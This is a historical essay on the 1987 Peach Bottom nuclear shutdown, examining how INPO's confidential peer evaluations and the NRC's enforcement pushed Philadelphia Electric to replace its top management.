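# The 1987 Peach Bottom shutdown and self-regulation by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

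## How US nuclear plants were overseen after Three Mile Island

On 31 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company (PECo) to shut down its Peach Bottom nuclear plant after reports that control room operators were sleeping on duty. People still cite the case because the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had warned PECo about the plant since 1984 and pressed for new top management after the shutdown.

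Self-regulation, in which companies create and fund the body that oversees them, does not usually have a good reputation. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling looked for models and found investment banks that had assessed their own risks badly before the 2008 crash, and power companies that had managed coal ash under a voluntary plan until a dam failed in Tennessee. INPO was its main example of an industry doing better, and it treated Peach Bottom as the episode in which INPO gained its authority. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite the nuclear precedent too. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, worries about the harm that "an AI Three Mile Island" would do to every AI developer's reputation.

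### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979, several water pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and part of one reactor's core melted. President Carter set up an inquiry, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny. It concluded that a utility could meet every regulatory requirement and still not be safe enough. It called for strict government standards and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, two months after the inquiry reported.

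They had a selfish reason to act so fast. Officials later told the scholar Joseph Rees that each nuclear utility had behaved like an island before the accident. Three Mile Island made that impossible, because voters and politicians drew little distinction between reactor owners. The reaction to an accident at one company's plant kept the whole American industry from expanding for more than thirty years. A utility with a spotless record could therefore lose its investment through the carelessness of a company several states away. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives this shared risk as the utilities' motive for supporting INPO. The chairman of American Electric Power told Claims Journal "We sink or swim together" for its 2010 article *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*.

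According to *INPO status and evaluation program*, a monograph from INPO's first years, the institute's staff rose from 36 in 1980 to 260, its budget rose from $11 million to $32 million, and every utility with a nuclear plant in operation or under construction became a member. By December 1981 INPO had evaluated 50 operating stations. Its president answered to a board made up mainly of utility chief executives, so the evaluators worked for the people whose plants they judged. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has called this a conflict of interest and has criticized both INPO and the NRC for being too lenient with some plants.

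### An INPO evaluation in the 1980s

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, so outsiders cannot easily see how they worked. The best source is Austin (1988), a letter to the NRC from PECo's chief operating officer, John Austin. With it, Austin forwarded a long criticism of PECo by INPO's president, Zack Pate, and INPO's working papers on Peach Bottom. These documents concern a single troubled plant, but the procedure in them looks routine.

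A team of INPO staff and "peer evaluators", experienced people on loan from other utilities, spent about two weeks at the station. They worked from a set of written performance objectives. One was that managers and supervisors should monitor and assess what went on at the station to improve it. The objectives were broader than the NRC's regulations and set a higher level of performance, but INPO let each utility decide how to meet them.

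The evaluators watched people work and wrote down what they saw. An evaluator following a shift handover would record who briefed whom, which panels the incoming operators checked, and whether they knew which pumps were out of service, and would then draw a conclusion about the handover. The team based its findings on many such observations, tied each finding to a performance objective, and attached a recommendation. It also listed recurring problems from its earlier reports on the plant, so that management could not easily present an old weakness as new.

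The team then presented the results at an exit meeting with the company's top executives. At PECo, both the chief executive and the chief operating officer attended. Pate could send them extracts from the field notes beforehand, and the company could contest individual items, sometimes successfully. After the formal presentation, INPO spoke with the executives more privately and offered judgements that it deliberately kept out of the written report, such as whether managers were willing to confront poor work, or whether staff believed that head office would back them if they did. It also told the executives its overall rating of the plant.

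The company then responded in writing. INPO's (1981) report on the Robinson plant in South Carolina is an early example. The team presented its findings at the plant on 6 March 1981 and discussed the utility's responses with management on 19 May. INPO found the responses satisfactory but asked the utility for written notice as it reached its main target dates.

When a plant did badly in an evaluation, INPO sent a small team back some months later for a "progress check", which took five days at Peach Bottom, and scheduled the next full evaluation earlier than usual. Around 1990 the usual interval between evaluations was about 17 months, but after one poor result at Peach Bottom, INPO planned to return within nine months.

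The rating put the plant in one of five categories, with 1 the best. Pate's papers mention only the bottom two by number, and they describe category 5 as "marginal". In January 1986 Pate wrote that INPO had evaluated 44 plants since December 1984 and had placed only three, apart from Peach Bottom, in the lowest category. In 2011 the Deepwater Horizon commission described grades from 1 to 5 and said that no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. The scale has apparently changed since, as current descriptions of INPO give four grades. The commission also wrote that a 5 triggers a shutdown. That may have become the practice later, but Peach Bottom received a 5 in January 1986 and closed only when the NRC ordered it to, almost fifteen months afterwards.

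### Why utilities listened

INPO could generate peer pressure, meaning pressure on a company from others in the same industry, but it could not fine a utility or grant or take away a licence. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by the auditors who work for Congress, states that INPO issued no regulations and had no legal authority over its members.

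Much of this pressure ran through the chief executives. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, around 2010 INPO's president gathered them once a year in a closed room and revealed the grade of every site. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it there and then. At the dinner for the wider conference, INPO named only the plants with a 1, a grade that a former head of nuclear operations at a large utility compared to an Academy Award. The details may have been different when PECo's chief executive was attending, but INPO was already comparing plants by then, since Pate used the figure of 44 plants to persuade him that Peach Bottom was an outlier.

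Utilities also had a financial reason to cooperate with INPO. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers, pays for damage to a plant and part of the cost of replacement electricity when a reactor is out of service. NEIL made access to INPO's evaluation reports a condition of insurance, and in November 1984 PECo instructed INPO to send NEIL every report on the company's nuclear units. By 2010 NEIL was charging lower premiums for plants with the top ratings. It also required policyholders either to be active members of INPO or to show that they had equivalent oversight from another source, though none had ever tried the alternative. There is less evidence of financial pressure before the Peach Bottom shutdown. NEIL had the reports, but nothing in Pate's letter indicates that it had raised PECo's premiums or threatened its cover.

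All of this took place out of public view, and INPO's officials defended the secrecy to GAO. They said plant staff would speak less freely if their words might appear in a newspaper, and a utility that had to answer to the public for each criticism would become defensive and do only what the law required. They also said INPO's reports would make even a decent plant look bad, because they measured plants against excellence and so consisted largely of shortcomings. These are reasonable points, though the secrecy also shielded INPO's own work from scrutiny. GAO found that the public had missed out on some safety notices as a result. In about twelve cases over two years, the NRC had dropped a planned notice to the industry because INPO had already sent one, and INPO's notices, unlike the NRC's, were not public. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless.

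### The powers of the NRC

The NRC had the legal powers that INPO lacked. It wrote the regulations and issued the licences that utilities needed to operate reactors. Its inspectors carried out roughly 6,000 inspections a year, and resident inspectors worked at the plants full time. When a company broke the rules, the NRC could issue a notice of violation, impose a fine or, in a serious case, order the plant to shut down.

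The NRC also graded its licensees in writing. The Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, or SALP, came out of the government's studies of the Three Mile Island accident. According to an NRC paper of 1980, its purposes included identifying unacceptable performance, helping managers decide where to send their inspectors, and holding utilities in different regions to the same national standard. A board of NRC officials reviewed a licensee's performance over a long period and wrote a report. The NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1985) for Nine Mile Point 2, a reactor in New York State, covers the sixteen months to the end of January 1985. The board met that March, and the officials then presented their conclusions to the company. A SALP report covered much of the same ground as an INPO evaluation, including management, but the NRC, unlike INPO, could follow its criticism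 with an order.

In principle the NRC and INPO worked independently, but INPO's arrival led the NRC to cut back one of its inspection programmes. After Three Mile Island the NRC had been expanding this programme, in which teams of six to ten experienced inspectors examined how a plant's management controlled its work. They visited three plants in 1979, five in 1980 and ten in 1981. NRC staff who went along on early INPO evaluations found them similar to their own and more comprehensive, and in 1982 the agency reduced its programme to between three and six plants a year. GAO, which reported this, found no sign by 1991 that the NRC was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections.

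In the mid-1980s the NRC dropped the management inspections for a reason unrelated to INPO. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had suffered a string of equipment failures and operator errors soon after a management inspection. The NRC decided that its inspectors should inspect equipment first, and examine management only when they needed to trace the cause of a fault. This was a sensible response to Davis-Besse, but it was less suited to a plant where the problem was how people behaved on shift.

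INPO's warnings did not automatically reach the NRC. A utility had to report significant safety problems to the NRC, no matter who found them, but INPO's evaluation report stayed with the utility. The NRC's resident inspector could ask to read the report, and until August 1990 the NRC largely left that decision to each inspector.

### Rees and "communitarian regulation"

The standard account of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994). The title refers to the way one utility's accident endangers all the rest. Rees argues that the nuclear utilities policed themselves strictly, though most students of regulation expect self-policing industries to go easy on their members, and that INPO became a major force behind the improvement in safety after 1979. He calls the arrangement "communitarian regulation" and thinks other industries could learn from it.

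The term covers two things, and Rees gives each a chapter. One is an "industrial morality", a shared understanding of what a responsible operator or manager does, which INPO spelled out in its objectives and guidance. The other is "communal pressure", which members of the industry put on a company that falls short. The pressure depends on the morality, because a chief executive who does not accept the standard has little reason to be embarrassed at missing it.

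Rees drew on well over one hundred interviews. INPO's evaluations were confidential, so he could hardly have studied it from the outside, and the interviews gave him access that no earlier writer had had. They also make his account dependent on what people chose to tell him, and those who had built INPO or worked under it had reason to think well of it. The industry-wide safety figures in his appendix cannot isolate INPO's effect. INPO began work in the same years in which the NRC was introducing SALP and stepping up its inspections, so both could have contributed to a general improvement in the 1980s. Their contributions may be easier to separate at a single plant with dated letters from both overseers. Peach Bottom is such a plant, and Rees uses it to show peer pressure and regulatory force working together.

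### Philadelphia Electric and Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom stands on the Susquehanna River in southern Pennsylvania. In the 1980s it had two working reactors, Units 2 and 3, both in service since 1974. PECo operated them and shared ownership with other utilities, which were also INPO members. James L. Everett III was PECo's chairman and chief executive, and Austin was his second in command. PECo's newer nuclear station, Limerick, started up in the middle of the decade and earned good ratings, which the company later cited as proof that nothing was wrong at head office. Until the end of 1986, the vice president who oversaw Peach Bottom was also responsible for all of PECo's other power plants, both nuclear and conventional.

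## Warnings and the shutdown order, 1984 to March 1987

### INPO's evaluations of December 1984 and December 1985

INPO evaluated Peach Bottom for the fourth time in December 1984. At the exit meeting in early January, its representatives told Everett and Austin that the plant was improving slowly compared with the rest of the industry and that many of its problems were old ones. They said that managers and supervisors showed a "pervasive unwillingness" to confront poor work, and that plant managers expected higher authority to overturn any strong action they took. They also said that company tradition obstructed change much more than INPO normally saw, and that they suspected people were using it as an excuse not to change.

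These points come from a handout that INPO gave Everett at the time and that Austin later forwarded to the NRC. The handout describes slow improvement, but in January 1988 Pate summarised the same evaluation as "clear evidence of declining performance". Pate was writing after the shutdown and had reason to show that INPO had warned PECo clearly, so the handout is a better guide to what Everett heard.

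INPO came back in December 1985 and found much the same problems. Its team listed more than 431 deficiencies, 141 of which concerned how people did their jobs. Control room supervisors did not normally check the control panels or read the logs when they took over a shift, and one did not know that a service water pump was running. Some operators outside the control room were reading unauthorised material. One operator moved his shift handover to the proper place, apparently because INPO was there, and then told the evaluator that handovers normally happened in the locker room and that supervisors knew about it.

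On 3 January 1986, four days before the exit meeting, Pate sent Everett extracts from the field notes. He wrote that standards at the station were "unacceptably low" and that the lack of progress was "disturbing". At the meeting, INPO put Peach Bottom in category 5 and warned that such shortcomings could combine to reduce the margin of safety in a serious event. It also questioned whether PECo was keeping the commitment to excellence that every utility makes on joining INPO, but did not say what would happen if PECo was failing to keep it.

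PECo's managers had studied the findings and came ready to dispute them. They won on four or five items, and the discussion then centred on those. Pate was worried enough to write to Everett again on 13 January. He complained that PECo was using its knowledge "to defend the status quo", and pointed out that Peach Bottom would still have far more deficiencies than most plants even if INPO dropped a fifth of them. He wrote that nothing would improve until Everett personally acknowledged the need for change.

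Everett replied that Pate had misread the meeting. He wrote that his staff had challenged the debatable findings to help INPO improve its inspections, and that he fully accepted that the management of Peach Bottom needed "significant improvement". He promised not to rest until INPO rated the plant among the best. According to Austin's covering letter, PECo had also drawn up a Peach Bottom Improvement Program in 1985 that addressed every issue its overseers had identified by then. But another plan did not answer INPO's complaint of January 1986, which was that PECo had already written higher standards but failed to get them followed on the shop floor.

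The progress check in April 1986 showed that little had changed on shift. An INPO evaluator recorded that a shift technical adviser, an engineer who assists the crew, had kicked the operator of the running reactor behind the knee in the control room, making his legs buckle, and on another occasion had thrown a pad of notepaper at him. The control room supervisor saw the horseplay, but neither he nor the shift superintendent reprimanded the adviser. The team also found that after a diesel generator and a transformer went out of service, the crew took 23 hours and 40 minutes to verify that two backup pumps worked. The plant's rules required them to do this at once. In May, Pate told Everett that several areas were improving but that the same kinds of problems continued.

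### The control rod error and the NRC's warnings

Operators had made a more serious mistake on 18 March 1986, when they withdrew a control rod out of sequence while starting up Unit 3. Control rods hold back the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. During a startup, operators withdraw them in a fixed order so that no single rod has too strong an effect, and a computer normally blocks any move out of order. That computer was apparently out of service. In December 1983, INPO had written to its members about a run of similar errors, warning that they could damage the fuel or, at worst, the reactor core. Peach Bottom's training coordinator had put INPO's follow-up report on the operators' reading list, but the operations engineer took it off.

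Pate raised the error privately with Everett and Austin in April and stressed that PECo had not trained its operators on the earlier cases. But all four people involved had passed tests on control rods in late 1985, with scores between 82 and 93 per cent, and the INPO evaluator who had visited the plant in March judged that poor training was probably not a major factor. If the evaluator was right, the crew knew the rules and did not follow them, which fits INPO's other findings about supervision better than a gap in training does.

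The NRC fined PECo $200,000 for the error in June 1986. Gallo (1987), in *Enforcement History*, listed the NRC's actions against the plant from 1981 onwards, including six fines between March 1983 and February 1987 that totalled $485,000. The earlier fines concerned matters such as radiation protection and a breach of containment integrity. In its *Order Modifying License Effective Immediately* of June 1984, the NRC had also objected to the operators' practice of shutting a reactor down by scramming the control rods (driving them rapidly into the core) one at a time. It required PECo to appraise how it wrote and reviewed its procedures.

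The SALP report of June 1986, which covered the ten months to the end of January, focused on management. NRC officials found no evident sign that managers were involved in improving operations, and criticised them for a "defensive attitude" and for concentrating on compliance instead of the root causes of problems. INPO had told Everett much the same five months earlier. The NRC may have had a better opinion of the operators. TMI-Alert's *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by a local group that opposes the plant, quotes an NRC report from June 1986 as describing "well qualified individuals with a positive attitude". If the quotation is accurate, the NRC had not yet connected management's failings with conduct in the control room.

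The NRC treated the SALP report as urgent. Its executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official, wrote to Everett, PECo's chief executive, on 12 June and asked him and his senior officers to come to Washington, where they met on 1 August. Meanwhile, a special "diagnostic" team inspected the plant for two weeks. In early November the executive director and the NRC's chairman met Everett privately in Atlanta, where INPO has its headquarters. Leaders of both the NRC and INPO had now told Everett in person that they were worried about Peach Bottom.

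PECo responded with a second, broader plan, the Peach Bottom Enhancement Program, and put the manager of Limerick in charge of operations at both sites. At the end of 1986, when two senior executives retired, it created a vice presidency responsible only for the two nuclear plants. These were real changes, but they left Everett and Austin in place and took effect only months before the shutdown.

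### The better rating of November 1986

INPO evaluated Peach Bottom again in October 1986 and, having seen progress in a number of areas, improved its rating from 5 to 4 in November. But the papers it gave Everett still listed 23 findings that repeated or carried over earlier ones, compared with 25 in 1985 and 26 in 1984. INPO also reviewed the incidents PECo had reported over the previous 22 months and attributed 20 of them to inadequate guidance and supervision of the operators. It planned a progress check in six months and a full evaluation in ten to twelve, a slightly slower schedule than after the category 5 rating.

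The NRC later found that control room staff had been sleeping on duty for at least the five months before the order of 31 March 1987, or since about the end of October 1986. INPO therefore improved the plant's rating at about the time the known sleeping began, or after it had begun. The rating covered the whole plant, including maintenance and radiation protection, so some of the improvement may have been genuine. INPO had also said in November that PECo still needed to enforce its new standards among the workers. But the rating combined all of this into one number, which improved when it should have worsened.

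### The General Electric engineers

In late 1986 PECo hired six engineers from General Electric, which had designed Peach Bottom's reactors. The engineers had operating experience, and PECo assigned them to the shifts to help make the operators more professional. Both overseers were pressing PECo to do this, so the hiring was probably an indirect result of the warnings.

The operators resented the engineers. Pate thought the resentment probably made the operators' behaviour worse, and one witness later described a crew keeping a General Electric engineer out of the area around the controls. According to Pate's letter, which Austin forwarded, the engineers first told PECo's management about the operators' conduct and went to the NRC when that failed. Pate does not say which managers they told, or when.

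People who reported safety problems at Peach Bottom had reason to be cautious. According to Gallo, the NRC fined PECo $50,000 in February 1987 over the dismissal of an employee who had engaged in protected activities, a legal category that includes raising safety concerns. The engineers did not work for PECo, which may have made it easier for them to speak up.

### The tip and the order

On 24 March 1987 a confidential source called the NRC's headquarters and reported that operators at Peach Bottom were sleeping on duty. Pate identifies the General Electric engineers as the whistleblowers, but the NRC's papers do not name the caller. The NRC's regional office sent inspectors to watch the control room around the clock. *Peach Bottom Shift Inspection Watch List* (Cowgill, 1987) lists their shifts from Friday 27 March. An investigator spent the weekend interviewing witnesses. In *OI and Region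 I Cooperation on Peach Bottom* (1987), Victor Stello, by then the NRC's executive director for operations, credited those interviews with establishing an immediate safety concern.

PECo's vice president for nuclear operations had heard about the allegation on 26 March, without names or times. The next day he ordered that anyone in the control room who appeared to be asleep be suspended immediately and recommended for dismissal. If the engineers had already complained to PECo, either their complaint had not reached him or he had not acted on it.

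The NRC delivered its order by hand at 11.30 am on Tuesday 31 March. Unit 2 was already out of service for refuelling. Unit 3 was at full power, and the order gave PECo 36 hours to bring it to cold shutdown, in which the reactor's cooling water is below boiling point. The operators started at 11.40 am and finished by midnight. PECo also had to explain within seven days how it would comply with the rules while the plant was shut. It could not restart either reactor until the NRC had approved a detailed plan for safe operation.

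The legal ground was that the NRC no longer had "reasonable assurance" that PECo would run the plant safely. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018) reprints the order's central passage. Stello wrote that PECo "knew or should have known" that its operations staff were unwilling or unable to comply with the NRC's requirements, and had failed to correct them. He concluded that continued operation was "an immediate threat to the public health and safety". No accident had occurred, and the NRC did not claim that the equipment was unsafe. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987), which regulated PECo's prices, noted that the order also cited earlier cases of inattention and called the plant's record of following procedures "poor". Once the NRC knew about the sleeping, the years of warnings and fines that had failed to prevent it helped to justify the shutdown.

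### What the NRC established and what witnesses alleged

The order's findings were fairly general. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) repeats them. One or more of the control room staff, including licensed operators and shift supervisors, had at times slept or been otherwise inattentive, particularly on the shift from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. Those in charge of the shifts, and the plant managers above them, either knew and condoned this or should have known and stopped it. This wording covers both complicity and neglect, so the NRC did not have to decide between them. In slides for a May briefing of Pennsylvania officials, the NRC went further and stated that management had been aware of the problem and unable to correct it.

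The same slides give four examples under the heading of findings:

- All three operators were asleep while the shift supervisor read a magazine.
- All the operators gathered around a computer to play a game.
- The shift superintendent, the shift supervisor and two operators were asleep, with the third operator in another room.
- A shift superintendent slept for an hour and a half.

The NRC described its corroboration as extensive. The evidence came from interviews, since no inspector had caught these crews asleep. Stello (1988) later wrote to the commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that the investigation's first phase had also confirmed reports that operators sometimes left the control room area unattended and read material unrelated to their work.

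Some of the best-known details come from PECo's internal investigation and have weaker support. An INPO manager who read the investigation's files at the company's headquarters in December 1987 found about seven inches of interview records and a table of allegations against each operator, but no written analysis or conclusions. Pate's letter lists what "one or more" interviewees had reported, including rubber band and paper ball fights in the control room, an occasion when everyone there was asleep, and another when only one person was present with the reactors at power. One witness said that a crew had thrown out a quality assurance inspector and laughed about it afterwards. Others described staff elsewhere in the plant asleep under a coat on a table, or locked in a hut with its windows covered. Some of these accounts overlap with what the NRC found, and they may all be true. But TMI-Alert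 presents the rubber band and paper ball fights as established fact, while Pate's letter reports them as allegations.

PECo also passed on two allegations about NRC inspectors. Gutierrez (1987), in *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*, recorded a call of 21 May from a PECo lawyer, who had heard that an operator twice had to wake an inspector during a night shift, and that inspectors had distracted operators by socialising with them. The NRC's Office of Inspector and Auditor investigated and substantiated neither allegation. The first concerned the night of 29 to 30 March, during the special watch. The inspector had become very tired and left the control room to revive himself, as his instructions required, while a colleague stayed. The operator who had supposedly woken him could not say whether he had ever been asleep. The second allegation had too little detail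 to pursue. The inquiry was internal to the NRC, but the investigators interviewed PECo's operators and checked the inspectors' movements against the plant's computer log of control room entries and exits.

### What the overseers missed

The NRC had come close to discovering the problem in June 1985, when one of its regional inspectors saw the operator at Unit 3's controls sitting with his eyes closed and his head tilted back during a night shift. The operator denied being asleep. He said he had been trying to make the inspector think he was, and PECo's own investigation accepted this, according to the NRC's inspection report. In February 1988, Thomas Murley, the NRC's director of reactor regulation, testified to Maryland's members of Congress that the explanation showed poor judgement and a negative attitude to safety.

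The explanation that the operator was playing a trick on an inspector should have been alarming even if it was true, because he would not have been watching the reactor. The NRC held a conference with PECo, asked how the company would prevent a recurrence, and took no enforcement action. The next entry on Gallo's list about an operator who seemed to be asleep is the shutdown order. The NRC appears to have treated the incident as one man's lapse. A series of unannounced night visits might have shown whether other operators were doing the same.

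INPO missed the sleeping too. The papers from 1984 to 1986 that Pate attached to his letter record horseplay, careless handovers and unauthorised reading, but do not mention anyone sleeping. Pate nevertheless wrote in 1988 that PECo had had "more than ample warning" about the unprofessional conduct of the shift crews and the lack of supervision. That is fair on supervision, which INPO had correctly identified since January 1985 as the reason standards were low.

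INPO's evaluation method probably explains much of this. PECo knew when the evaluators were coming and prepared its staff for the two-week visit. Crew members did kick each other in front of an INPO evaluator, but they would have been less likely to fall asleep in front of one. The General Electric engineers were on shift for months, including at night, which was too long for any crew to hide its usual behavior.

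Pate, by contrast, concluded from the engineers' experience that PECo had made things worse by sending in outsiders instead of strengthening its line organisation, the chain of managers who ran the plant. He may have been right about the resentment, but those managers had tolerated the sleeping or failed to notice it, and the outsiders told the NRC about it.

Both overseers also kept taking their concerns to the same two or three people. Pate's chronology does not record INPO approaching PECo's board of directors before the shutdown. For more than two years, INPO had tried to persuade Everett and Austin to fix a problem that it attributed partly to their head office.

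## The change of management and the restart, April 1987 to 1989

### The recovery plan of August 1987

Shortly after the shutdown order, Everett asked Pate for outside advisers. Pate chose four senior nuclear managers from well-run utilities and one of his own assistants, and the five-member Industry Panel began work in April 1987. Its job was to learn the facts behind the sleeping, review PECo's recovery plan and recommend improvements. In a memo that Austin later forwarded to the NRC, Pate told the members to expect about a week's work each, spread over three visits, and gave them neither a charter nor a chairman.

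The panel could only advise, and PECo made little use of the advice. On 24 June its members told Everett and Austin that they had strong reservations about the company's failure to accept responsibility at head office. In Pate's opinion, PECo did not review its plan properly with the panel before sending it to the NRC on 7 August.

The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) lists the four root causes that PECo gave: poor leadership by the plant's managers, delays in training replacement operators, a station culture that dated from conventional power plants and from before Three Mile Island, and head office's slowness to recognise how serious the problems had become. The last of these understated head office's failure. Many of the remedies concerned the operators, who would take a course to correct their attitudes, undergo psychological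 assessment and personally commit to a new code of conduct. A quality control inspector would watch every shift full time.

On 28 August, Pate told a committee of PECo's board, which had asked him for a briefing, that he thought the company was wrong to blame the operators. He had watched crews at every commercial light water plant in the country and for twenty years in the nuclear navy, and he believed that operators everywhere had much the same ability and pride in their work. If those at Peach Bottom behaved far worse, he reasoned, management must have created the conditions for it. He based this on experience, not measurements, but INPO's earlier evaluations supported his view.

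PECo's best counter-argument was Limerick's good ratings. Pate replied in his later letter to the board that new plants run by experienced utilities had all done well in recent years, because the utilities sent their proven people there. Compared with those plants, Limerick was about average or slightly better. An older plant without this advantage was a fairer test of head office, and Peach Bottom had failed that test.

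He also gave the directors a list of faults at head office. Maintenance, engineering, security and personnel at Peach Bottom depended on departments that the nuclear managers did not adequately control, and too many layers of management separated the plant manager from Everett. PECo had made extensive changes at the plant since March but no evident ones at head office. Pate warned that the NRC might well approve the plan, and that any improvements probably would not last.

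Pate also complained about the Independent Group Association, which represented employees. He believed that PECo, in trying to avoid a formal union, had given up more authority than utilities with unions had. In July the company had announced drug testing in a letter to the association's president, bypassing the plant's managers. In September the association accused the new head of the station, Admiral Dickinson Smith, of threatening employees who filed grievances, and INPO staff found copies of the accusation posted around the plant. Pate saw this as a threat to Smith's authority and did not discuss whether the accusation was true.

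### The NRC rejects PECo's account

Austin went to Atlanta on 10 September to rebut the briefing. He told Pate that PECo's consultants, the Management Analysis Company, had found that the problems were unique to Peach Bottom. The next day the consultants' president told Pate that the problems originated in the corporate organisation, and that he had made this clear to Everett and Austin weeks earlier. Pate wrote that he was not accusing anyone of dishonesty, but the consultants' written report of June supports their president's account. It mentions a lack of managers with experience outside PECo and confusion over authority at several levels of management.

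Also on 11 September, a senior NRC official telephoned a member of the Industry Panel to complain that PECo was blaming the operators for everything, and the panel member told PECo the same day. Everett and Austin therefore knew what both overseers thought when they met the NRC's commissioners in public on 14 September, but they still attributed the trouble mainly to the plant.

The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, told PECo's executives that their "corporate management problems are just as serious" as the operators' mistakes. He said it was also very serious if they had not known what was going on, and that he was nowhere near ready to authorise a restart. Afterwards Austin told a panel member that PECo had expected roughly that reaction. But a trade newsletter, Inside N.R.C., reported that some people in the industry wondered whether Zech was telling PECo's top executives to step down.

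On 8 October the NRC deferred its review of the plan because PECo had not dealt with its past inability to find and correct its own problems. PECo announced a reorganisation the next day. In a revised plan of 25 November, it conceded that corporate management had failed to recognise how severe the problems were and so had not done enough about them, but Everett and Austin were still in charge.

### INPO returns to category 5

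INPO evaluated the idle plant in September and gave it a 5 again. It sometimes postponed a rating when a plant had been out of service for a long time, but decided it had seen enough to rate Peach Bottom. Under INPO's definitions, a 5 meant that performance was below the industry's acceptable standard and the margin of safety was measurably reduced. If INPO found that a plant lacked an adequate margin of safety, its procedures called for it to ask the utility to shut the plant down or not start it up.

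The problems extended beyond the control room. PECo had no effective preventive maintenance programme and had not learned properly from events at other plants. According to the local group Three Mile Island Alert, INPO counted more than 6,000 open maintenance requests and found that 22 of 23 drawings in the radioactive waste control room were out of date. INPO also suspected that the decline was partly due to the loss of technical knowledge when experienced staff and managers left.

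At the exit meeting on 29 October, Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him all this when PECo had just reorganised. Pate later called the remark one of the most disturbing aspects of the visits. But two weeks after the meeting, he had praised the "open attitude" of the corporate staff in a letter to Everett. He may have meant the staff and not their chief executive, or he may have been softer in routine correspondence than after he decided to go to the board.

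INPO also struggled to find out what had happened on the night shifts. In early December it heard that the misconduct had been worse than PECo had admitted. A panel member asked Austin to let INPO and the panel read the company's internal investigation. Austin refused INPO but offered to show the material to one panel member in January. Pate telephoned him on 7 December and insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts. After a long conversation, Austin agreed to let one INPO manager read the files at head office three days later.

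The NRC had received the findings of the same investigation in August, so for about four months it knew more about the sleeping than the advisers PECo had invited to help. INPO could only keep pressing PECo until the company relented.

### The Pate letter

Pate met three representatives of the board in Atlanta on 16 December. On 11 January 1988 he sent their chairman, Robert Harrison, a twelve-page letter with the evidence attached. He called the shifts' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed the corporate nuclear organisation for letting it develop. PECo had removed the shift superintendents, the plant manager and others at Peach Bottom from their jobs, but apparently nobody at head office had faced consequences. Pate thought operators there and at other plants would conclude that PECo had made them scapegoats.

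Pate recommended that PECo analyse its investigation files properly and write a report, cut back the checks that bypassed the line organisation, and change its corporate culture. He said that changing the culture would take more than moving the same managers into new positions or hiring one outsider to run the nuclear side. Pate did not name anyone who should leave, but he wrote that the board should exercise "accountability" when it brought in new people, and that responsibility for the situation with the employees' association fell "squarely in the office of the CEO".

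The list of recipients was as important as the contents. Pate supplied a copy for every director, and in a separate letter he asked Everett to show the document to the plant's insurer, NEIL, to its other owners, and to the NRC's chairman, executive director and regional administrator. INPO had told PECo in October that it preferred evaluation reports not to reach outside organisations, but now it wanted everyone with power over the company to read its criticisms.

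### The departure of Everett and Austin

PECo sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January. Austin wrote in a covering letter that it raised "no new substantive issues" and that he, Everett and the senior nuclear managers accepted full responsibility for the company's inadequate response.

The sources disagree about when Austin and Everett left. Three Mile Island Alert, which relied largely on local newspapers, dates Austin's resignation to 3 February, five days after he signed the covering letter. Everett was still in office on 12 February, when he introduced the second part of Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* with an open letter to employees. He wrote that changes in culture "must start at the very top". According to the NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1988), the company announced on 7 March that Joseph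 Paquette would take Austin's former job as president and chief operating officer. Three Mile Island Alert has Everett retiring on 13 April, whereas the NRC puts both departures in March. The NRC may have used the date of the March announcement, and the newspapers the date of the formal handover. Paquette also succeeded Everett as chairman and chief executive, and Corbin McNeill became executive vice president in charge of nuclear operations.

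Three Mile Island Alert attributes both departures to INPO's criticism. The timing supports this, as Austin left about three weeks after the directors received the letter, and Everett within about three months. But the directors had other reasons to act. The NRC's order had by then kept the plant closed for more than nine months, and Zech had made clear what he thought of the management. Even if INPO had done nothing, PECo might eventually have had to replace its leaders to get approval to restart.

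The shutdown also cost PECo $58 million in 1987, and earnings fell from $2.60 a share to $2.33. Newspapers reported the loss on 27 January 1988, a week before Austin resigned. In February the state's Public Utility Commission ordered PECo to cut its rates by $37 million a year until Peach Bottom could restart. These losses explain the directors' hurry, but the directors could also have responded by seeking the quickest possible restart under the existing executives, as PECo had tried to do in August. Pate's letter made that much harder, because the NRC, the insurer and the co-owners would all know that the industry's own experts expected such an attempt to fail.

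There is less evidence that the co-owners forced the change. Public Service Electric and Gas, Atlantic City Electric and Delmarva Power sued PECo over the shutdown, but not until 27 July 1988, after both men had left. The co-owners may have complained privately before then, and the letter would have given them grounds to.

Most plausibly, the NRC's order made the situation unbearable for PECo, and the board learned from INPO's letter whom to blame. INPO had made many of the same criticisms since January 1985 without persuading Everett or Austin to act. It succeeded once PECo needed permission to reopen and Pate stopped relying on the two executives to act on criticism of themselves.

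### Rees's reading and the question of a leak

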